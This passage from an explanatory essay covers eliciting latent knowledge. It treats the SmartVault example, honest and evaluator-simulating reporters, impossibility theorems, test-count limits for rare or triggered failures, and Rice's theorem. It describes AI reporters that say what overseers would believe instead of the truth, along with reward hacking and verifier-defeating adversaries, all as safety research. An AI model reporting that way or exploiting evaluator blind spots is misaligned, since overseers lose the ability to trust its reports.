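# The Computational Complexity of Eliciting and Verifying Latent Knowledge in AI Systems

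## The problem and the terms used to state it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report accurately what it has worked out about the world, on matters that the people questioning it cannot observe. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to make machine-learning systems act as their developers intend. The problem belongs partly to machine learning and partly to theoretical computer science. An honest answer may be present in a system's internal computation but require too much computation to extract, and every practical test may fail to distinguish a system that answers honestly from one that does not. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input, provides the terms for describing when extraction or testing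 is infeasible.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" to mean hidden from whoever asks the question. The party answering may have better instruments, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope. Until then, astronomers had only inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Alternatively, both parties may receive the same data when only one can interpret it. For example, a drone and its operator may share a feed of laser-ranging points that means nothing to the operator, while the drone's software turns it into shapes and distances. The drone example is more instructive for complexity theory because both parties have the same evidence and differ in what they can do with it.

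### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem through a thought experiment in which an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its central component is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. People only have to recognise a video in which the diamond is safe, so they don't need to understand the actions.

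The weakness is that the video doesn't capture everything. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake produces an excellent video, and so does a plan in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). The search can select such a plan without any intention to deceive, because it selects for footage that looks good and tampered footage looks good. If the predictor forecasts the tampered footage correctly by taking the tampering into account, its internal computation must somewhere reflect the tampering, and that information is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra cameras would help, but whether they would help enough against very sophisticated plans is a matter of luck, and they would rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

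The proposed alternative is to ask the system. Developers attach a second output component, called the *reporter*, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on easy scenarios, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for everyone to see, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard scenarios.

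The problem is that two different reporters fit this training data. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state represents. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator ignores the points and runs the human's inference on the actions and the footage.

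The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on the easy scenarios, so they receive the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and the data favours neither. A single labelling mistake gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues still treat mistakes as a side issue, since the data fails to distinguish the two even when every label is right.

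The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers when tampering leaves the camera images unchanged. After a public contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* described two worlds with identical camera images. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because it works from the images, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Using such pairs as training data requires someone to label them, and nobody can label the pairs that matter most. People who stage the tampering know the truth and can label some cases, but only for tampering that humans can devise, and the worry is about plans beyond human ingenuity.

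### The setting in symbols

Write x for an input to the predictor: the footage so far and a proposed plan. On input x the predictor computes an internal state z(x), and from that state it produces its visible output y(x), the predicted footage. The *target variable* v is the quantity in the predictor's computation that the answer is supposed to state, so its value on input x is v(z(x)). The reporter reads the state and gives a report r(x). The requirement is

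r(x) = v(z(x)) for every x in D,

where D is a stated set of inputs, the domain. A reporter that meets the requirement *tracks* the target variable on D.

A human simulator has the form r(x) = h(x, y(x)), where h is the conclusion a person would draw from the visible evidence. Let T be the part of D that the training data covers. The vault case is difficult because h(x, y(x)) equals v(z(x)) throughout T, and training uses data only from T.

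The requirement depends heavily on the choice of D and on the word "every". If D is only T, the human simulator tracks the target. If D includes every input the hardware could process, a reporter that is honest in all realistic situations may fail on some input that never occurs. The claim that a system "answers honestly" therefore has no definite meaning until D is fixed. Because the reporter must be right on every input in D, one that is right on 99.99% of them does not track the target. This strictness matters because the SmartVault searches for plans whose footage looks good, and such a search tends to find inputs where appearance and reality differ. A low average error rate is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for, say, a spam filter.

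In a toy version of the problem, the input is two bits. The first records whether a thief has taken the diamond, and the second records whether a photograph of it is on the lens.

```
def predictor(taken, photo):
    z = 1 - taken            # internal bit: 1 if the diamond is in the vault
    image = max(z, photo)    # visible bit: 1 if the camera shows a diamond
    return z, image

def direct_translator(z, image):
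    return z                 # reported bit

def human_simulator(z, image):
    return image             # reported bit
```

The target variable is the internal bit itself, v(z) = z, and the domain is all four inputs.

| taken | photo | internal bit z | image | direct translator | human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
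| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

If the training set contains the top three rows, both reporters score perfectly. Only the bottom row, theft behind a photograph, tells them apart.

The toy example has four inputs, so we can answer any question about it by reading the table. For a version that can be hard, let the input be a plan of n bits, and let `taken` and `photo` be the outputs of two small programs that read the plan. The table then has 2ⁿ rows. At n = 300, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although the code may still fit on a page.

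### What the setting idealises

The largest idealisation is that v exists as a definite function. In the toy, somebody wrote the line that defines `z` and added a comment saying what it means, but a trained network has no such comments. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knowledge", and they leave the final verdict on whether a model really knew something to human judgment. They offer a list of informal signs instead. For example, the question should concern something unambiguous in the outside world, and some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with that thing, with the correlation causally responsible for the model's lower loss. They also limit themselves to "narrow" questions, which are already meaningful to the person asking.

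One of their border cases shows why the restriction matters. Overseers who believe that miasma causes flu are questioning an AI whose model of the world contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. The answer is arguably "yes", because something real produced the pattern they call miasma. But their concept is too loose to have a definite counterpart in the AI's internal state, so no fact about that state settles the question. For that question v is not well defined, and Christiano and colleagues would not count a strange answer to it as a failure. The question "Is the diamond in the room?" is much less likely to have this problem.

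Friedl and colleagues, who say that the field has lacked a precise formal framework, stipulate that the system's beliefs can be represented as a causal model in which every variable has a unique name. A question is then the name of a variable, and an answer is a value for it. This makes v well defined and allows proofs. Whether a trained network contains anything that fits this description is a separate, empirical question.

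The setting also defines honesty as agreement between the report and the predictor's state, rather than with the world. If the predictor wrongly expects the diamond to be safe, a direct translator will report that it is safe, and this satisfies the requirement. The target in this toy setting is a single definite bit, whereas a realistic predictor would more likely represent a probability. The natural requirement would then be that r(x) is close to v(z(x)), which may be easier to meet and to check than exact equality.

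These simplifications limit positive results more than hardness results. If checking r = v is intractable even when the checker has an exact definition of v, it is probably still intractable when v is vague. The main exception is that it might become tractable if the requirement were relaxed to approximate agreement. A method that verifies a report against a given v, however, still requires someone to define v, and for a large network that may be most of the work.

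### Four tasks

The phrase "solving ELK" covers at least four tasks, and trouble with one need not carry over to the others.

A direct translator is a program that computes v from z, and one question is whether such a program exists within a stated size and running time. With no limit on size, one always exists on a finite domain, because a table can list the right answer for every state, but for a state of n bits the table needs up to 2ⁿ lines. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center told contest entrants to assume the unfavourable case, in which the translation can be very complex to specify while simulating a human stays easy. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In their example, the predictor tracks individual cells, while the humans see only how many cells are alive in each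 block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A direct translator has to contain the exact cell pattern behind each kind of object, so it gets longer as the objects get bigger.

The translator could be a short program and still be slow to run. For example, "simulate every atom in the building and look for the diamond" takes one line to state but would take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues require the system with a reporter attached to run in about the same time as the original system, so even an honest translator would fail this requirement if it needed a century per answer.

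A direct translator could be short and fast to run but very hard to find through training. Similarly, a 128-bit encryption key is short and decrypts a message almost instantly, but a person without it who tries keys one at a time may need 2¹²⁸ attempts. The 2021 problem statement also limits the computation for this search to about as much as it took to train the original model. Christiano and colleagues examine proposals to find a direct translator by penalising long or slow reporters during training, and judge them inadequate.

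The final task is to confirm that a given reporter is a direct translator, which can be hard even with the reporter's full code. Several contest entrants suggested spotting human simulators by their resemblance to a model of human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that any reporter has a more complicated, deliberately scrambled version that resists this kind of inspection. Many researchers think that a strong form of such scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If it is, someone could have the whole program and learn little more from it than its answers. The 2021 problem statement includes no separate test of the finished reporter, so confidence would have to come from an argument that the training strategy works. Anyone who receives a reporter without such an argument would have to confirm it from scratch.

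In the toy example, all four tasks are trivial. The translator is `return z`, which runs in one step and which anyone can find and check by reading. The tasks become difficult in larger systems only because of their scale and the missing comments.

### The vocabulary of hardness

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". For example, Euclid's method of repeated division can quickly decide whether two numbers share a common factor, even when they are hundreds of digits long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* discusses this problem alongside satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Algorithms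 can solve both problems for any input, given enough time, but satisfiability appears to need far more of it, since every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

If a formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment proves it, and anyone can check the assignment quickly. *NP* is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a *certificate*, that can be checked in polynomial time. In the enlarged toy, the question "Is there a plan on which the human simulator gives a wrong report?" is in NP because such a plan is itself a certificate. We can check it by running the predictor on the plan and comparing the two bits.

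*coNP*, the counterpart of NP, is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. The question "Does this reporter match the internal bit on all 2ⁿ plans?" is in coNP because a single plan on which they differ proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" answer may have no short proof, and most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that some coNP problems lack short proofs for their "yes" answers. This matters for ELK because people want to establish that the reporter is right on every plan, and that claim has no obvious certificate.

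A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the correct answer on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts Alan Cobham's 1965 argument that the difficulty of computable functions is as intrinsic to them as uncomputability is to other functions, so a better machine removes neither. But undecidability, including the general form known as Rice's theorem, arises only for programs whose running time or inputs have no fixed bound. The enlarged toy has a fixed n and always stops, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation a checker would need to go through all 2ⁿ plans and be certain.

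Hardness results usually concern the *worst case*, meaning the input of each length that requires the most computation. The *average case* can be very different. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs roughly 28 million comparisons for a shuffled list of a million items, but about 500 billion if the list is already in order and the method always uses the first item as its dividing point. So a proof that no fast algorithm handles every instance of a problem leaves open whether the instances that arise in practice are easy. Christiano and colleagues use "worst case" in a related sense. They reject a training strategy if they can describe even one coherent predictor, however unlikely, that holds the right answer while the reporter produced by the strategy gives a wrong one. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning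 soon after systems surpass people. A worst-case hardness proof is a serious matter by that standard, but for a developer checking one particular network it is only a reason for caution, since it doesn't settle whether that network is hard to check.

How much computation verification takes also depends on what the verifier may inspect. A *black-box* verifier can only submit inputs and read the answers. A *white-box* verifier may also read the code, the weights and the internal states. Suppose that in the enlarged toy example only one of the 2ⁿ plans combines theft with a photograph. A black-box verifier with no hint about where to look will need about half of 2ⁿ queries, on average, to find the plan that exposes the human simulator. A white-box verifier can identify the simulator by reading `return image` in its code. The Alignment Research Center suspected that better training data alone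 would not solve ELK, and told contest entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box".

A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a bad system and *complete* if it never rejects a good one. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. In the original four-row toy example, a verifier that approves a reporter only when its code reads exactly `return z` is sound but not complete, because it rejects `return 1 - (1 - z)`, which gives identical answers. A verifier that tests only the top three rows of the table and approves any reporter that passes is complete but not sound, because it approves the human simulator. Testing all four rows is both sound and complete, but the same procedure takes 2ⁿ tests for a plan of n bits.

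## What testing a system's answers can and cannot establish

With unlimited computing power, the vault's owners could run the reporter on every possible plan, but they still couldn't mark its answers on the plans where the footage hides a theft. The evidence leaves open whether a theft occurred, and more computation can't settle that. Even when somebody can mark every answer, failures may be so rare that a feasible number of tests finds none. More testing helps with this second problem, and simple arithmetic gives the number of tests required.

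### A formal model of questions and answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize the missing-evidence problem using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams connect variables with arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A. Chance variables describe the world, a decision variable, D, represents the AI system's answer, and a utility variable, U, represents the reward it receives in training. The diagram fixes every probability except those for D, which come from the system's *policy*, its rule for answering given what it observes. Friedl and colleagues treat the whole system as one agent, which combines the predictor and the reporter from the vault example.

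A variable is *observable* if the developers can see its value during training, and *latent* if they cannot. In the vault, the footage and the agent's answer are observable and the diamond's location is latent. The developers choose a *training strategy*, which consists of a reward function and a learning algorithm. The reward may depend only on observables, so the developers cannot reward the agent for stating the diamond's true location. The algorithm collects data from situations the developers can set up and uses it to train the agent.

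The framework has one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer about a variable Y is *truthful* if it equals the real value of Y. It is *honest* if it is the value that the agent considers most probable. If P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities and o for what it observes, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

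Under this definition, an agent that gives the diamond a 60% chance of being safe answers honestly by saying "safe".

Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to show that an honest answer can be untrue. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he occasionally makes a wrong offside call. The other has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they have been bribed, and he overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest when they make these mistakes, but the first lacks information, while the second has the information and a bad model of the world.

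They prove in Theorem 4.1 that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent with neither problem. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, about *regret*, the expected reward that an agent forgoes compared with the best possible policy. If an agent's regret stays below δ across a wide range of changes to its environment, its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most Cδ, for some constant C. Suppose the agent's observations determine the value of Y. The true probability of the correct value is then 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the correct value is the agent's best guess, so an agent that states its best guess states the truth.

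The theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward that meet some further conditions, one of which is that the answer must not alter the parts of the world on which its reward depends. A vault whose guards rush in whenever the agent says "stolen" could violate that condition if the reward depended on what happened next. The requirement that the observations determine Y is also demanding. But for agents that meet the theorem's requirements, training for correct answers also trains for honesty, as long as someone can recognise a correct answer.

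All of this assumes that both diagrams contain the same variables, which rules out cases like the miasma question. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, so it does little to weaken the negative results below. It matters more for Theorem 4.1, because a real system might represent the world with quite different variables.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

In the paper's main example, an agent reads a piece of code and says whether it is correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels for training. Suppose the training set contains only code that the engineer can judge, so every label is right. An agent that learns to report correctness and an agent that learns to predict the engineer's verdict will then both get perfect scores in training. Later they meet code with a subtle flaw that the engineer would miss, such as a search routine that fails only on lists of more than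 a billion items. The first agent will call this code incorrect, and the second will call it correct.

Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator's verdict to the diagram as a variable E and set the reward to 1 when D = E and 0 otherwise. They assume that the evaluator always gives the most probable answer given its observations, calculated from a correct model of the world. They acknowledge that this is too optimistic, but it isolates the difficulty. Such an evaluator never reasons badly or runs out of computing time, so it can go wrong only because its observations leave the answer open.

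Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that in some situation the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. With such an evaluator, every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one whose policy is optimal in every training situation, is dishonest. Suppose the engineer passes 80% of snippets with a certain kind of flaw that the agent can recognise. On snippets with this flaw, the answer "correct" earns the reward 80% of the time and the honest answer only 20%. If the engineer instead mislabels 10% of snippets unpredictably, the honest answer still earns the reward 90% of the time, so random mistakes don't have this effect.

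The word "every" is justified only under exact optimality, which real training rarely reaches. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Theorem 5.1 therefore describes the limit of ever more thorough optimisation, which a particular network may not reach.

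Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator is right in every training situation and wrong in at least one situation outside training. Under this assumption, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output one that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts rather than an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator because the evaluator need not be a person, but it is otherwise the same as the human simulator in the vault example.

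The proof compares two reward functions. U rewards the answer that is most probably true, and Ũ rewards the answer that matches the verdict. In training, the verdict is always the most probably true answer, so U and Ũ have the same optimal policies. In at least one situation outside training, the verdict is wrong, and the policies that are optimal under Ũ do badly under U. An agent that is optimal under Ũ everywhere is also optimal under U throughout training, so it counts as robustly capable. A strategy that may output any robustly capable agent may therefore output this one. The last two steps come from the paper's Lemma 1, which applies to any pair of goals that training cannot distinguish.

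This argument holds regardless of computing power, because no amount of it lets a procedure tell apart two agents with identical training records.

The developers could also test the finished agent on code from outside the training set. If it calls a snippet incorrect that the engineer approved, it isn't just repeating the engineer's verdict. But unless it also supplies an input on which the code fails, the engineer cannot tell whether it has found a flaw or made an error. When it agrees with the engineer, it may be reporting its own assessment or repeating the engineer's.

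### How much the theorem rules out

The title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* overstates the result. Theorem 5.2 applies only to strategies that are indifferent between all robustly capable agents. It proves that such a strategy *may* produce a human simulator, but gives no probability. The conclusion would hold even if this happened once in a billion training runs. The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee that such a strategy will avoid producing a human simulator.

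Nearly the same reasoning applies to tasks where people usually worry little about generalisation. Training a system on sums of numbers below a million cannot guarantee correct sums above a million, because some rule fits all the training data but gives wrong answers above a million. People trust such systems when they have reason to think that training favours the right rule and can check a few large sums. The vault is a worse case because the rival rule, saying what people would believe, is a natural one for a system to learn, and because people cannot judge the answers in the cases that would expose it.

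The indifference condition is therefore crucial. The paper's abstract omits it, stating that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But a learning algorithm may use only behavioural feedback and still be more likely to produce some agents than others that score equally well. Harris and colleagues review evidence that neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, learn simpler functions first. If the honest reporter is simpler than the human simulator, this tendency helps. In the unfavourable case that the Alignment Research Center told contestants to assume, the human simulator is simpler, so the tendency favours the simulator. Theorem 5.2 doesn't establish which case is realistic.

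### Strategies that are not indifferent

Harris and colleagues tried to influence the choice by describing the evaluator to the model. Each training prompt stated how reliable the feedback was, and prompts after training described an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s measured the evaluator's suggestibility and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The training prompts gave the value of s, and the test prompts set it to zero, a value absent from training. The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6%, against 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones.

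That average covers nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to respond to the description, and three kept agreeing, as the original model did. The researchers could tell which runs had succeeded because they knew the answers to the sums. Nobody could sort the runs this way if the questions were about a latent variable. The task was also easier than the vault because the feedback already favoured true answers whenever s was below 1, so the model only had to extend a pattern that was partly present in its training.

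*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a related method, in which a model learns a second, "honest" persona that comments on the model's behaviour. In a model trained to use fictional tricks for gaining reward, the persona detected the behaviour with 96% accuracy, though according to the paper some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable. This figure also comes from a case where the experimenters knew the truth.

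Feedback based on the agent's internals would break the indifference more directly. In the toy example, a reward that depended on the computation could be higher for `return z` than for `return image`, even on inputs where both give the same answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work, but it requires a way to recognise the right computation, which is itself a hard problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI system without human ratings of its answers. It shares an author, Francis Rhys Ward, with the impossibility paper. The training data is first converted into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations become statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, such as "the guard reported at noon that the diamond was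 in the vault". A network then learns to assign probabilities to statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the records and a fixed starting assumption called the prior.

When a record contains the guard's claim that X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, even though no record shows whether X is true. Training adjusts the probability of "X is true" according to how well it helps explain the records. Users then ask whether X is true, which is a different query from what a guard or an owner would say about X and has a different answer.

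This gets around Theorem 5.2 because the training objective has exactly one minimum, the posterior, so two predictors that agree on every record but disagree about the diamond cannot both reach it. The approach then depends on the prior and on what the statements mean. The variable labelled "the diamond is in the vault" has to refer to the diamond, and not to what a careful observer would conclude. Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable with a deviant meaning would explain the data less economically, because it has to fit measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and reports from many sources. They treat this as an assumption to test by experiment. It seems plausible for ordinary facts that many independent records bear on. It is weakest for tampering that deceives every sensor and every witness, because the deviant and intended meanings then fit the records equally well.

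Bengio and colleagues also claim that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They bound the probability by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider need many coordinated false answers, and C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The bound has a short proof if C is finite, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

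The paper says that eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved" by the design. The network might hold beliefs in its internal representations that it never states. The paper lists requirements for converting raw data into records but gives no finished algorithm, and its accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. With finite training, the network may still give confident wrong answers to some rare queries. The safety argument also doesn't cover harm from a single mistake, and one false report about a diamond could be enough to lose the diamond.

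### How many tests rare failures require

Now assume that the labels are available, so that someone can mark any answer the testers choose to examine. Let p be the probability that the system answers wrongly on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If the testers draw m inputs independently from that same distribution, the probability that none of them exposes a failure is (1 − p)^m. To exclude a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, they need

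(1 − p)^m ≤ 0.05, which gives m ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3.00 / p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests (2,995,731), all of them passed. The 95% means that if the true rate were one in a million or higher, the system would pass every test at most 5% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule as ln(1/η)/p tests, where p is the failure rate and η is the accepted chance of missing the failure.

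Suppose next that the system takes 64-bit inputs, all equally likely, and fails on exactly one. Then p is 1/2⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the number of random tests needed is 3.00 × 2⁶⁴, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁹.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Time for 95% at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 microseconds |
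| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 1,750 years |

The number in the bottom row is larger than the number of possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, because independent draws often repeat an input. Testing each input once would take a third of the work and give certainty. Unlimited computing power would therefore make it possible to find every rare failure if each input had a label, but it would not supply missing labels.

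Machine speeds are also misleading if people have to label the answers. One person marking an answer every minute without a break would need 5.7 years to mark 3 million. Even after passing a test of that size, a system that answers a billion questions a day could give nearly 1,000 wrong answers daily if its error rate were just under one in a million.

Drawing test cases from the right distribution may be harder than drawing enough of them. If the vault's search procedure examines a billion plans and the reporter is wrong about one in a million, the search can choose from about 1,000 plans that the reporter is wrong about, and it doesn't choose at random. Finding no errors in 3 million randomly chosen plans would therefore be little evidence that the reporter is right about the plan the search selects.

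Srivastava puts a number on the mismatch. Suppose that a system may fail only on certain trigger inputs, and that these turn up with probability ε in testing and δ in use. Let L be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others. From m random tests, any estimate of the risk in use then has an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

in the worst case. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then driven in snow. Say that snow appears in one test scene in 10,000 and in half of the scenes the car meets in use, that the testers run 1,000 scenes, and that the car either copes with snow perfectly or always fails in it. The tests have about a 90% chance of including no snow, in which case the results look the same for a good car and a bad one. The formula gives an expected error of at least 11 percentage points.

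A tester can also use earlier results to choose the next input, but Srivastava shows that this helps little if failures are randomly located. Suppose that each input independently has probability ε of being a failure. A pass on one input then gives no information about the others, so each new test finds a failure with probability ε, and the chance of finding any failure within m tests is at most mε. A 95% chance of finding one needs at least 0.95/ε tests, or 950,000 when ε is one in a million. Compared with random draws, choosing inputs this way reduces the number of tests by at most a factor of about three.

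This lower bound depends on the assumption that failures follow no pattern, but real failures often do. A tester who thinks of combining a theft with a photograph may find the vault's weak spot on the first attempt, and one failure in a trained network can suggest where to look for others. Testers cannot rely on such patterns, however, when someone may have deliberately hidden the failure or when they have not imagined its cause. The bound also does not apply to a white-box verifier.

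## Rice's theorem and reports about internal variables

A white-box verifier can read a reporter's code, so it does not have to wait for a rare failure to appear in a test. An ideal verifier would read the code of any system and decide, always correctly and in finite time, whether the system's report equals its target variable on every input. No such verifier can exist if the systems may be arbitrary programs with inputs of unlimited length. People who make such claims about AI usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about a program's outputs, but tracking also involves an internal variable, so the theorem needs adapting before it applies.

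### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem covers programs in any general-purpose programming language, run with as much time and memory as they need. Theorists usually state it for *Turing machines*, idealised computers with an unlimited memory tape that can carry out any algorithm. Such a program may run forever on some inputs, and the function it computes then has no value there. A property is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function, gaps included, either both have it or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is:

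For every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and decide correctly, in finite time, whether that program has the property.

For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the word "safe". An algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, but this doesn't conflict with the theorem, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same function.

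The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. Suppose somebody had a program `halts(p, x)` that always determined correctly whether program p stops on input x. Then we could write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop_forever()
    else:
        return 0
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

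The proof of Rice's theorem uses a *reduction*, an argument that a solution to one problem would also solve another already known to be unsolvable.

1. Take a non-trivial semantic property S, and suppose that a program `has_S(p)` decides it.
2. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that it lacks S. (If it has S, use the opposite property, "lacks S", throughout. Swapping the answers of `has_S` gives a decider for it.)
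3. Because S is non-trivial, some program q has it.
4. For any machine M and any input w, write the program

```
def n(x):
    run(M, w)      # ignores x, and may never finish
    return q(x)
```

5. If M halts on w, then n gives the same output as q on every x, so n has S. If M runs forever on w, then n never outputs anything, so n lacks S.
6. `has_S(n)` is therefore true exactly when M halts on w. This would solve the halting problem, so `has_S` cannot exist.

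Writing n's code from M and w is mechanical, and `has_S` only has to read that code, so nobody needs to run n.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also describes an adversary that defeats any proposed verifier. The adversary contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the adversary's own code. It then misbehaves on some input if the verifier approved it, and behaves well if the verifier rejected it. This construction requires an adversary with enough time and memory to run the verifier, so it fails for a network that performs a fixed amount of computation per answer when the verifier needs more. Verifying such a network may still be hard, but for a different reason.

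### From outputs to internal variables

Each of the two programs below takes a whole number x, computes a target variable v and a report r, and outputs only r. The expression `x % 2` is the remainder when x is divided by 2.

```
def a(x):
    v = x % 2
    r = v
    return r

def b(x):
    v = 1 - x % 2
    r = 1 - v
    return r
```

Both programs return 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. In `a` the report equals the target variable on every input, and in `b` it never does. So two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them tracks. Tracking is therefore not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Melo and colleagues overlook this when they list "does this network ever reach a certain internal state?" among their examples of semantic properties.

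*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) provides terms for the distinction. A *trait* is any set of machines. It is *semantic* if it includes every machine that computes the same function as one of its members, and *syntactic* otherwise. Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but it doesn't settle whether a syntactic trait is decidable. Having fewer than 100 lines is a decidable syntactic trait, while having an even number of lines and halting on every input is an undecidable one. We could use an algorithm that decided the second trait to find out whether any program halts on every input, by first adding a blank line if the program had an odd number of lines.

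Fox also proves that a syntactic trait is undecidable if it consists of a non-empty semantic part and finitely many further machines. This criterion doesn't cover tracking either, because the semantic part of tracking is empty. Any program that tracks has a counterpart with the same outputs but a mismatched target variable, as `a` has in `b`.

One way to bring tracking under Rice's theorem is to make the internal variable part of the output. Let q be a program that outputs pairs of values. Whether q stops on every input with two equal values depends only on the function q computes. Some programs have this property and others lack it, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable. Now put q inside a program that stores the first value as its report and the second as its target variable:

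```
def wrapped(x):
    r, v = q(x)
    return r
```

This program tracks on all inputs exactly when q always stops and outputs a matching pair. An algorithm that decided tracking for arbitrary programs would therefore decide whether q has this property, which is impossible.

The drawback of this argument is that it relies on programs that may never answer. In the proof of Rice's theorem, n either behaves exactly like q or stays silent forever. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always answers, so one might hope that tracking becomes decidable once we know that the system always stops. A reduction directly from the halting problem shows that it does not. Take any machine M with its starting input already in place, and write:

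```
def p(t):
    v = t % 2
    if halted_within(M, t):    # simulate M for t steps
        r = 1 - v
    else:
        r = v
    return r
```

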